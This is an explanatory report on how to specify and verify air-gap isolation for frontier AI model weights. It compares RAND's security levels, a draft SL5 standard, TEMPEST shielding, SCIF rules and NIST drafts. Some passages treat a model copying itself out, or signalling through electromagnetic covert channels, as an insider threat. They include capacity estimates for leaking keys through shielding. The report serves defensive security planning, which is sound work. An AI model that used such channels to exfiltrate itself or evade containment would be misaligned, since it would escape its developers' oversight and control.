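# Air-Gap Requirements for Frontier AI: How to Specify Them and Who Could Verify Them

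## Air gaps, covert channels and what AI developers need to protect

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer system and outside networks. Governments use air gaps for classified networks, and the companies that issue the internet's security certificates use them for their most valuable signing keys. Security specialists now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable current models. They mainly want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI developers, calls for training and internal use of such models to take place on a network with no outside connections.

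The term "air-gapped" does not specify what must not cross the gap. Computers emit radio waves and sound even when no cable leaves the room, staff come and go, and a system with no output would be of little use to its owner. A developer could therefore meet a requirement that says only "air-gapped" and still leak an encryption key, and an inspector who found no network cable would have learned very little about whether the key had leaked.

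### What crosses an air gap in ordinary use

Certificate authorities, for example, are companies that vouch for the identity of websites by signing digital certificates with a secret key. A thief who had the key could impersonate any site, so the authority keeps the computer that holds it offline. The signed certificates still have to get out. Under *Ballot SC040* (2021), a proposal that never came to a vote in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-setting body, staff would have exported them briefly, on an external drive or through a device that passes data in one direction only. They would also have copied activity logs to an outside system at intervals. The sponsors wanted to drop the usual quarterly vulnerability scan for offline machines, because plugging in a scanner creates its own risk.

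An AI developer has far more traffic to manage, because training data and software have to come in and research results have to go out. Thiergart and colleagues let outside data in after screening it in a separate staging area, and they move the largest transfers between sites on encrypted physical media. Their "air-gapped" network can span several cities over encrypted links, and they list as an open question whether anyone can secure such links against state attackers.

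The certificate industry has argued for years over how to define "air gap". In a September 2017 exchange with a participant who signed as Tim, Neil Dunbar asked for a definition that would survive "excessive lawyer parsing" and that an auditor could honestly confirm. He thought a laptop should fail if it had a wireless adapter that its owner merely promised not to use. Tim replied that the rules first needed a defined security perimeter. Without one, a company could connect its protected machine by cable to badly guarded systems and still comply, so long as none of them connected to the public internet.

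CA/Browser Forum members took up the definition again in 2022, proposing that air-gapped systems have no physical connection and that data move between them "only manually, under human control". One proposal added "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, feared that readers would think they could meet the wireless condition with a software setting. Josefowitz wanted a separation that nobody could overcome without leaving physical evidence, such as an unexpected cable. The Forum's current rules, in force since July 2025, use the wording "physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems", which does not mention the drive full of certificates.

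The US government also uses "air gap" in another sense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *logical perimeter* uses the term for the place where a competent authority reviews a system's output before it goes any further. In this sense, an air gap is a checkpoint, and a network cable might run up to it.

The direction of data flow also matters, because a measure that works in one direction may do nothing in the other. Dunbar wanted the gap to keep malicious data from getting in, while AI developers worry at least as much about weights getting out.

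### Covert channels, side channels and emanations

Information can also cross an air gap without anyone carrying it. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that something inside a system deliberately uses to send information out. The sender might be malicious software, hardware that someone tampered with before delivery, or the AI model itself. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

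A covert channel is therefore never a complete attack. Somebody must first get the sender inside, perhaps on an infected drive or with an employee's help, and the sender must then reach the secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes communicating across an air gap as the easier task once malware is in place. Reliably keeping senders out protects against every covert channel, including undiscovered ones, but this may not be possible against a state intelligence service.

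A side channel, which needs no sender, is a physical or timing trace of normal operation from which an outsider can infer secrets. A computer's power use varies slightly with the data it is handling, and an attacker who measures the variation can sometimes work out an encryption key. RAND cites a demonstration in which researchers recovered decryption keys from outside the room with equipment costing $3,000. Inspecting the target for malware would have found nothing, because the target was working normally. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, concludes that current AI hardware probably has weak defences against such attacks, and that proprietary designs make it hard for outside researchers to check.

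Emanations are the electromagnetic, acoustic, optical or power-line signals that equipment gives off as it works. A covert sender can deliberately manipulate them, while a side-channel attacker can just observe them. Some side channels don't involve emanations, such as timing differences that one program can observe while sharing a chip with another. TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the standards and tests that limit compromising emanations.

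People in the field often blur these terms. RAND notes that different circles use "side-channel attacks", "TEMPEST attacks" and "compromising emanations" for the same or overlapping things. The distinctions matter in a written requirement because different leaks need different defences. Shielding weakens emanations whether or not they are deliberate, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket. Restricting which software may run can stop a covert sender, but authorised software may still leak information through a side channel.

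### Capacity and attenuation

Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A letter of plain English text usually takes eight bits, so a channel with a capacity of 8 bits per second could carry about one letter each second. If a sender exceeds the capacity, some errors become unavoidable.

The total amount of data that escapes through a channel is its rate multiplied by the time it runs. At a steady 1 bit per second, a channel that nobody notices for a year carries about 31.5 million bits, or roughly 4 megabytes. Limiting the rate therefore limits the total only if the time is also limited.

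Attenuation is the reduction of a signal by a barrier, measured in decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic:

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power going in ÷ power coming out)

A barrier rated at 10 dB lets through a tenth of the signal's power, 20 dB a hundredth, and 60 dB a millionth. Each rating applies to one kind of signal over a stated range of frequencies. A wall's rating for radio waves doesn't indicate how well it blocks sound, and neither rating covers signals that leave along the power cable passing through the wall.

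It is tempting to treat a decibel figure as a limit on leakage, but the two quantities are only loosely related. In the simplest model of a noisy channel, which Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s, the capacity C depends on the range of frequencies available, W, and on the ratio of signal power S to noise power N:

C = W × log₂ (1 + S/N)

To estimate how many bits per second might escape from a room, an inspector needs to know how strong the signal is, how noisy the surroundings are and how close a listener can get, as well as the wall's attenuation. Adding 20 dB of shielding cuts the signal's power a hundredfold, but it doesn't reduce the channel's capacity to zero, and the sizeof the reduction depends on how the signal outside the room compared with the background noise beforehand. Capacity falls by only about two-thirds if the signal was a thousand times stronger than the noise, and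 by about 99 per cent if it was a hundredth as strong.

### What a developer has to protect

RAND gave two reasons for starting with the weights. First, they are the product of everything spent on a model, and a thief who has them needs little more than the computing power to run it. Published estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Second, the weights are comparatively easy to defend, because they take up terabytes, few uses require anyone to read them in full, and no one can memorise them.

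Encryption keys are much smaller than model weights, often a few hundred bits. One terabyte is about 30 billion times as much data as a 256-bit key, so a limit on outbound data that makes stealing the weights infeasible may not prevent theft of the key. Many specialists think a full set of weights could not feasibly be leaked through a side channel, according to RAND, but a key leaked this way could decrypt the weights or let an attacker pose as an authorised user. The key is useful only if the attacker can also get the encrypted file or reach the system that accepts the key.

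Research ideas and code fall in between, and vary widely in size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some, such as a complete training pipeline, run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. Participants in the paper's expert workshop observed that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal.

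Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, while a stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to exploit it. The idea may therefore be worth more than the weights to a well-equipped rival state, but may be worth almost nothing to a criminal group.

Finally, the system's integrity depends on what gets in. An attacker might poison training data, sabotage research or send a command to malicious software already inside. A command can be very short, so a cap on outgoing data offers little protection here. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft of the weights, leaving out integrity, model architecture, training data and source code. Thiergart and colleagues cover integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Their list of assets also includes a model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation and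 which often have to leave the protected network for the model to be useful.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of operation a system at that level should withstand. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, give rough upper limits on the attacker's resources.

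| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

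The insiders at SL3 have far less money and expertise than the syndicates, but they start with access. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker can also use state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, while SL5 covers the few operations they care about most.

RAND's claims get weaker towards the top of the scale. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet build an SL5 system. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029.

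These levels rest on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 specialists, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side-channel attacks were among the threats they disagreed about most. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights alongside level 2 of their parallel scale for ideas.

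A security level specifies which attacker to defend against, but not what must be kept from crossing the air gap. A standard can specify this in four main ways. It can prescribe how the facility is built, with shielded walls and filtered power, and rely on that design to keep signals in. It can cap the total data that may leave by any route in a given period, so that extracting the model weights would take too long to be useful. It can list the known covert channels and set a maximum capacity for each. Or it can concentrate on network connections, removable media and people, on the view that attackers will mostly use those routes.

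## What AI security documents now require by way of isolation

Published proposals for protecting AI models seldom use only one of these four approaches. Most combine building rules with output limits and controls on staff, and they disagree about how much of a developer's work belongs behind the air gap. They also differ in status. RAND offers its levels as a rough tool for calibration and warns readers not to treat them as a standard. Thiergart and colleagues write theirs in the form of a standard, as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, but so far they cover only the measures a developer would have to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

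### From an optional room to an isolated network

An isolated network first appears in RAND's scheme at SL3, as one of three options RAND suggests for making it hard for even authorised staff to copy the weights. Staff can work through interfaces that the security team has reviewed, run any code in an environment that caps its total output, or use a computer or network with no outside connections. With the third option, they may do anything with the weights, provided that the developer disables every external port and keeps storage devices from entering or leaving the room.

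SL3 therefore allows unrestricted access only in isolation. RAND calls this arrangement promising for research that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale, and would admit no more than 50 people. It depends on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. RAND also thinks it may get harder to be sure that nobody in the room is carrying a digital device.

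At SL4, physical separation becomes mandatory for every copy of the weights. The developer may keep them only in protected setups, such as a dedicated server with few, closely managed outside connections. Because some connections remain, this isn't an air gap. To compensate, RAND relies on hardware rather than software at the most critical points, with specialised hardware handling every external interface and hardware limits on the output rate.

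A protected setup can be one machine or an entire data centre. The developer chooses where to draw the boundary, and the rules then apply to whatever crosses it, including traffic to the developer's own offices. An inspector would therefore need to know where the boundary is before checking anything else. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 rules, although a more customised one might.

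SL5 requires a completely isolated network. Its rules on data transfer should stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers could not, for example, plug in an outside device to diagnose a critical fault. Isolation is far from sufficient at this level. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security, up from four at SL4, and each layer should hold even if all the others have failed.

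RAND makes a large exception for production use. The copies of a model that answer customers' queries have to be reachable, so they sit outside the isolated network. RAND thought that protecting these copies to SL5 would take new hardware, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that hold encryption keys but with an interface designed for machine learning. The exception limits how well the isolated network can protect a commercial model because, as RAND points out, a thief can target a less secure copy.

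Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by writing for a different kind of model. They mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. The public cannot reach anything on their network, so a model kept there could not serve customers directly. The rules apply to "covered models", which are those above a capability threshold that each developer sets for itself.

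### Two boundaries in the SL5 Standard

In the Thiergart draft, the outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, where the developer builds, trains and internally uses covered models. No external connection may cross this boundary. Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened space that follows selected US rules for SCIFs, the accredited rooms where the government handles its most sensitive intelligence. A researcher's office in San Francisco needs the same treatment as the data centre if its computers can reach the network. This closes the loophole Tim pointed out in the certificate industry's debate, where a protected system could still be cabled to badly guarded machines.

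Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing inside Red Zones.

The inner boundary surrounds each Weight Enclave, which holds the systems that need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Everything else stays in the wider network. This includes experiments that the model designs and codes itself, which run in confined environments with limited privileges.

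The draft describes Weight Enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but it also allows code to enter and other systems to query the model across a managed boundary. An enclave is therefore cut off from the outside world but not from the rest of the developer's network. In that respect, the inner boundary resembles RAND's SL4 more than its SL5.

A model that directs research has to send data out of the enclave all day, so the boundary can't be closed completely. Thiergart and colleagues instead put a physical cap on outbound data, which should hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. To stay under the cap, a developer might send only the model's answers, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine many results before sending them. The model could also send out a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out, but this could make the research worse, since the weaker model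 would be doing the detailed work.

The draft extends isolation to the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Data should arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator should be able to decrypt it, so that an attacker who has taken over the surrounding server still can't read the weights. Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial vendors' threat models leave out physical attacks. Existing chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to cause a leak. Chip makers need years to add such features, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

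### The single-facility rule

Each Weight Enclave must fit within one physical facility. A developer can have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer above the outbound cap must travel on encrypted physical media.

This rule could be very expensive. When developers split a training run between sites, the sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. A full set has one number per weight, so without heavy compression it is roughly as large as the model. A cap tight enough to prevent theft of the weights would also block this exchange.

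Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that large developers can get around the limits on space, power and cooling at any one data centre by training across several. They cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train a model together in near real time. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links, but they don't propose giving up the links.

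Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make distributed training infeasible. They offer one alternative, which they call speculative, in which sites run reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They invite evidence on the security of long-distance links and say it may change their requirements. Developers planning data centres now have to guess whether it will.

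### Emanations and side channels

The documents differ most on signals that leave without a network connection. At SL4, RAND asks only for protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on emanations. Machines that hold the weights should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. RAND says this level doesn't need anything like a SCIF, but a cloud provider would still have to give the developer's hardware its own room.

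SL5 adds what RAND calls advanced preventive measures against side channels, such as injecting noise and adding time delays. The model should also respond in constant time, so that an outsider can't learn anything from how long an answer takes. RAND asks for protection equivalent to the US government's rules for its most sensitive classified material. Each of these measures is specified by a technique or a comparison, and none sets a limit on how much information may leak.

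Thiergart and colleagues require shielding for every Red Zone. They also require shielded racks for the systems in Weight Enclaves that process covered models. The racks must provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The 100 dB figure comes from a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures.

They give two reasons for the racks: state adversaries can exploit electromagnetic emissions as a side channel, and an advanced AI model might use the same emissions as a covert channel.

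But the draft's appendix lists the attenuation level as an open question, and asks whether racks need the full specification or a reduced one. It also leaves open:

- which TEMPEST zone category applies to Red Zones;
- how far separate Red Zones must isolate their power, cooling and fire suppression from one another;
- whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building;
- what the cap on outbound data should be.

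A builder would need most of these answers before ordering materials. Two companies could follow the draft in good faith today and build very different facilities, particularly because which SCIF rules apply depends on the threat a developer puts first. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys may follow different rules from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The draft was still at version 0.1 when the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its web edition on 4 June.

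Requirements are stricter for research ideas than for weights at the same nominal level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several measures for level 4 of their scale for ideas, including radio-frequency shielding around selected systems and rooms, sensors that look for unusual emissions, noise generators, and soundproof rooms for the most sensitive conversations. RAND asks for none of this shielding for weights at SL4. The difference makes sense because a leak far too slow to carry a model could carry a training technique in minutes. A developer that wants level 4 for its ideas must also meet RAND's SL4 for the underlying weights.

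Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "air-gapped" more loosely than Thiergart and colleagues do. Their level 4 calls for "air-gapped production networks", which they describe as physically isolated from the public internet, with strict controls on transfers. Read literally, this description would allow a connection to another company's private network. At the same level, staff may still log in remotely to systems that contain sensitive ideas, though only from a few approved offices.

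Level 5 for ideas is closer to complete separation. The most protected work takes place in hardened, shielded facilities with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may do it remotely. Data moves between separate projects only on approved physical media, with two people present. Some developers might need living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect construction and accreditation to take years, and advise anyone who may want this level to talk to the national security community early.

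### What existing standards and NIST's draft leave out

The security standards most companies already use offer little help with any of this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares the most common ones, including NIST's catalogue and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. FAI found that none was designed for that purpose, and that they rarely recommend adequate controls on emanations outside classified settings.

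Some of the gaps affect where a boundary should go. Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences on traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators inside the cluster. Its volume makes inspection impractical, and the links have no natural inspection point. An attacker who gets in may therefore meet few further barriers, which strengthens the case for a strict outer boundary.

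Checkpoints are another gap. A long training run regularly saves its progress so that it can recover from a failure, and each saved file is a portable copy of the model. A boundary that encloses the accelerators but not the checkpoint storage would leave the weights exposed.

FAI recommends isolating the management network, which administrators use to restart, repair and update servers, and treating it as one of the most sensitive networks in the building. The network connects to a small control processor on each machine that works independently of the main operating system. Someone who looked only at the main data network could miss it.

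FAI proposed starting from NIST's catalogue and writing additions for AI training. Thiergart and colleagues published such additions the following month, including the controls on emanations that FAI had found missing elsewhere.

NIST has started its own work, after the US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, from July 2026, analyses threats and should lay the groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. The draft therefore doesn't cover walls that might contain a signal or guards who might stop someone from carrying a storage drive out.

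Guo and Tomlinson describe a connected facility. Its "access zone" has a gateway that takes requests from outside and returns the model's answers, and its storage systems fetch data from external sources and sometimes share it. They mention physical air-gapping once, as something operators sometimes need to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. That purpose concerns what enters the system and how personal or regulated data is handled, and has little to do with preventing theft of the weights.

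Guo and Tomlinson also note that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data passes through their gateways in either direction. They don't suggest a limit or say which data centres should set one. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. Even when final, the guidance will be voluntary for private companies.

### How far developers have committed themselves

AI companies helped write the most demanding of these documents. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though according to the acknowledgements, being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole draft. According to MATS's profile of Guy, one of the draft's authors, the team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier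 developers.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the first draft concentrates on what takes longer than that to build. A developer could complete all of this preparation without ever isolating a model.

Developers also publish their own safety frameworks. RAND cites two early ones from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as examples of companies matching safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND wrote its levels partly because outsiders had no shared way to judge how much protection the security measures in such frameworks would provide.

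### Designs, quantities and aims

The table below sorts the requirements into designs, quantities and aims. A design specifies something to build, install or forbid. A quantity sets a measurable figure. An aim describes a result and leaves the method to the developer.

| Document | Status | Isolated zone | Form of the requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, SL3 | Benchmark for calibration, 2024 | Optional: a computer or network where staff use the weights freely | Design |
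| RAND, SL4 | Same | All stored weights, with a few managed connections | Design, plus a limit on output rate |
| RAND, SL5 | Same; not achievable in 2024, in RAND's judgement | Weights not in production use, on a completely isolated network | Design, plus an aim: protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 Network | Preliminary draft, version 0.1, March 2026 | Development, training and internal use of covered models | Design |
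| Thiergart and colleagues, Weight Enclaves | Same | Systems with direct access to the weights, each enclave in one facility | Design, plus two quantities: 100 dB of rack shielding (under review) and an output cap (no figure yet) |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 4 | Descriptive framework, July 2026 | Production systems that use highly sensitive ideas | Design |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 5 | Same | All work on the most protected ideas | Design |
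| FAI | Think-tank analysis, February 2026 | Management networks | Design, in outline |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Initial public draft, July 2026; comments closed in September | Training data, in some cases | Aim: untainted and legally compliant data |

These documents mostly specify designs, and those who set the only firm figure for emanations may lower it. None sets a maximum capacity for a covert channel. The nearest equivalents are limits on output, but these apply to connections the developer knows about and would not slow a signal that leaves by another route.

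## The case for specifying how the facility is built

The AI proposals mostly specify designs because they draw on government rules that do the same. For decades, the US government has protected classified computer systems by prescribing walls, distances and cable routes. Standards for factories and nuclear plants similarly prescribe network boundaries. These rules seldom mention covert channels. The best argument for them is that a good enough barrier weakens a signal whether or not anyone knew to look for it.

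### Rooms for secret intelligence

ICD 705, a directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, governs SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) turns it into building instructions. A SCIF's perimeter includes its walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, plus every duct, pipe and conduit that passes through them. Builders should minimise these penetrations, bring electricity in at a single point and avoid routing other tenants' utilities through the room. Most duct openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) need steel bars or a grille.

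The suggested standard wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of plasterboard on studs, sound insulation inside, and sealant at the top and bottom. It should achieve Sound Group 3, which means someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as conference centres, need Sound Group 4, where even loud singing or brass music is faint or inaudible outside. Both ratings are based on what an unaided human ear can hear. The acoustic rules are meant to stop people from overhearing conversations by accident, and they exclude "deliberate technical interception".

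Plasterboard does little to stop radio waves, and a SCIF doesn't need radio shielding by default. A government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) reviews the plans and decides whether shielding is needed. The decision depends partly on how much a signal would weaken before reaching the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area that the owner can control or search. A SCIF in the middle of a large military base may need no shielding, while one in a shared office building may need foil in the walls, treated windows and electrical breaks in metal pipes.

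A developer could therefore truthfully say that its data centre follows SCIF construction rules even if the building has no radio shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a trade guide to shielding published by In Compliance Magazine, reports "growing confusion" about what SCIF specifications require.

### TEMPEST limits and shielded enclosures

TEMPEST standards limit the emanations equipment may produce and take account of the distance and barriers between the equipment and a possible listener. NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A assumes that a listener could be about a metre away, perhaps in the next room, level B about 20 metres and level C about 100 metres. A companion scheme sorts locations into zones by how much a signal weakens on its way out, so an organisation can put equipment that emits more in better-protected places.

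Where distance isn't enough, builders can enclose the equipment in metal. The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called NSA 94-106, is the source of the 100 dB figure in the Thiergart draft. It lets the contractor choose the shielding material but sets out in detail how to test the enclosure.

The test team places a transmitting antenna on one side of the barrier and a receiving antenna on the other. It measures magnetic fields at four frequencies, electric fields at five and radio waves at four, covering 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The transmitter should be inside the enclosure if possible, because the secret information is there. The team must test around the door frame, air ducts, filters and accessible joints, and at least once for every 180 square feet (about 17 square metres) of surface. The lowest attenuation it finds becomes the rating for the whole enclosure.

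Power lines need filters that reduce signals by at least 100 dB over the same frequency range. The filters must run at full load for ten hours before testing. The enclosure should keep its rated attenuation for at least five years of normal use, including repeated opening of the doors, without major maintenance.

### Cables between secure rooms

*Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), known as CNSSI 7003, sets the US rules for carrying unencrypted secret data between protected rooms through less secure areas. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for classified government networks. The instruction emphasises detecting attempted intrusions over preventing them. Installers should normally run the cable in plain view so that inspectors can see any tampering. A hardened metal conduit must stand at least an inch clear of most walls and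 ceilings, with permanent seals at every joint. If part of the route is hidden, the conduit needs an alarm.

The preferred way to connect separate sites is approved encryption. CNSS advises against protected cabling in high-threat locations and bans it in areas where nobody controls access. The 2015 instruction is still in use. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a US defence checklist dated June 2026, cites it and recommends alarmed conduit for cables above suspended ceilings.

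### The general control on leakage

NIST's catalogue of security controls is much less specific. Its control PE-19, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, is a single instruction to protect the system from leakage through electromagnetic emanations. It gives no frequencies, distances or limits, and it does not cover sound. An optional enhancement, PE-19(1), adds a requirement to follow national policies on emissions security, which again means TEMPEST. A separate control, SC-31, explicitly covers covert channels.

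None of NIST's standard baselines includes PE-19, so few companies are likely to come across it by accident. A developer that followed FAI's advice and built on the baseline for high-impact systems would have to add PE-19 separately.

### Zones in factories and one-way links in nuclear plants

The international standard for industrial control systems, IEC 62443, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are groups of communication links between zones. The owner assesses the risk to each zone, assigns the zone a target security level from 1 to 4 (unrelated to RAND's levels) and chooses protections for the zone and its conduits. At the highest level, the owner must be able to isolate critical networks both physically and logically.

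This method requires an owner to account for every intended connection, which would help with the forgotten management networks that FAI describes. But an assessor who checks every listed conduit could still miss a covert channel, which is in effect a conduit that nobody drew on the diagram.

For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also restricts the direction in which data can flow. NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010), the notice that introduced Regulatory Guide 5.71, tells operators to identify their critical digital assets and protect them with a "defensive architecture" and a set of security controls. The guide's model architecture has five levels, with the systems most important to safety and security at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware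 carries data in only one direction.

The guide isn't binding in itself. A draft of its revision, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, presents it as one approach the regulator's staff consider acceptable for meeting the underlying regulation. The final revision (NRC, 2023) gives clearer guidance on defence in depth, drawing on inspections and documented attacks.

An AI developer can't simply copy the nuclear architecture, which protects against a different danger. A plant operator mainly fears that someone will send a malicious command to the reactor's control systems, so it blocks incoming data and lets readings out freely. A developer worried about theft would have to reverse the diode, which would stop the weights from leaving through that link but would also block research results. A developer that needs data to flow both ways has to control how much leaves or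 what it contains, which a diode can't do.

### Why a barrier may be the better requirement

The strongest reason to specify barriers is that they work against channels nobody has discovered. At a given frequency, a metal enclosure weakens a radio wave by the same factor whether it comes from a screen, a power supply or a component that no researcher has thought to misuse. A standard that lists known covert channels needs a new entry whenever someone finds another. A barrier also keeps working after malware gets inside, which matters if the attacker is a state that can tamper with hardware before delivery.

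Inspectors can test a barrier without knowing anything about the attack. An NSA 94-106 test requires antennas, a signal source and a receiver. It doesn't require malware or access to the model or the developer's code. Two competent teams testing the same wall should get similar results, which no one could promise if they were searching a building for unknown covert channels.

A building standard also doesn't give attackers a list of weak points. A standard that set a limit for each channel would show them which methods its writers took seriously and how much leakage those writers would tolerate. This advantage is modest because academic researchers have published covert-channel experiments for years.

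Finally, buildings take longer to change than software. A company that pours concrete in 2027 without considering shielding may have to choose in 2029 between an expensive rebuild and a different site.

The claim about unknown channels needs qualifying, because each barrier blocks only some kinds of signal. The NSA's radio tests don't measure sound, light, heat or vibration, and researchers have reported receiving some signals through shielding. A building standard therefore still depends on a list, but one of physical routes rather than attack methods. That list has the advantage of being shorter and changing more slowly, though it can still have gaps.

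### Deliberate senders

TEMPEST grew out of concern about equipment that leaks information by accident. The official US definition of *compromising emanations*, in NIST's glossary, covers only "unintentional signals" that would disclose information if someone intercepted and analysed them. A laboratory can approve a computer because its emissions during normal work are acceptably weak, but that result no longer applies if malicious software later makes the computer emit signals on purpose.

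This is a serious problem for limits on equipment. It also affects SCIFs that rely on distance, because a CTTA who decides that a room needs no shielding has to make an assumption about how strong its emissions will be. The acoustic rules have a similar gap, since they are written for a person listening by ear to people talking.

Shielding is in a better position because the NSA tests it with a purpose-built transmitter, so the measured attenuation doesn't depend on assumptions about normal equipment. On paper, PE-19 covers deliberate leaks too, because its guidance defines leakage as "intentional or unintentional". But an organisation that satisfies it by buying approved low-emission equipment has dealt only with unintentional leaks.

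Even so, shielding may not stop a deliberate sender from leaking a key. The table below applies Shannon's formula to two hypothetical signals, each spread over a 1,000-hertz range of frequencies, with and without a 100 dB barrier. The capacities are theoretical limits that a real sender would fall short of.

| Signal strength before shielding, compared with noise | Capacity before | Capacity after | Minimum time to leak a 256-bit key after shielding | Minimum time to leak 1 terabyte after shielding |
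| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times stronger | About 10,000 bits per second | 0.00014 bits per second | About 20 days | About 1.8 billion years |
| 10 million times stronger | About 23,000 bits per second | 1.4 bits per second | About 3 minutes | About 180,000 years |

The barrier protects a terabyte of weights in both cases. Whether it protects a key depends on the strength of the original signal, which a deliberate sender may be able to raise above what a test of normal emissions would show. A building standard meant to protect keys therefore needs to specify the strongest sender the building should withstand.

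### Secret limits

Private companies can't read all of the rules they would have to follow. The Thiergart draft cites NSTISS's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), known as TEMPEST/1-92, which the director of the NSA classified as Confidential. The public knows it through a transcription by Cryptome (1999), a website that publishes government documents. One of the appendices to TEMPEST/1-92 is entirely about how to classify information about emanations.

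The threat assessments behind SCIF designs are also classified. A CTTA consults an NSA list of technical threats when reviewing a site, and information linking a threat level to a particular location is normally classified too. A developer without government help could copy the design of an existing SCIF but might never learn which threat its designers had in mind. That would make it hard for the developer, and for outside critics, to judge whether the design suits an AI data centre.

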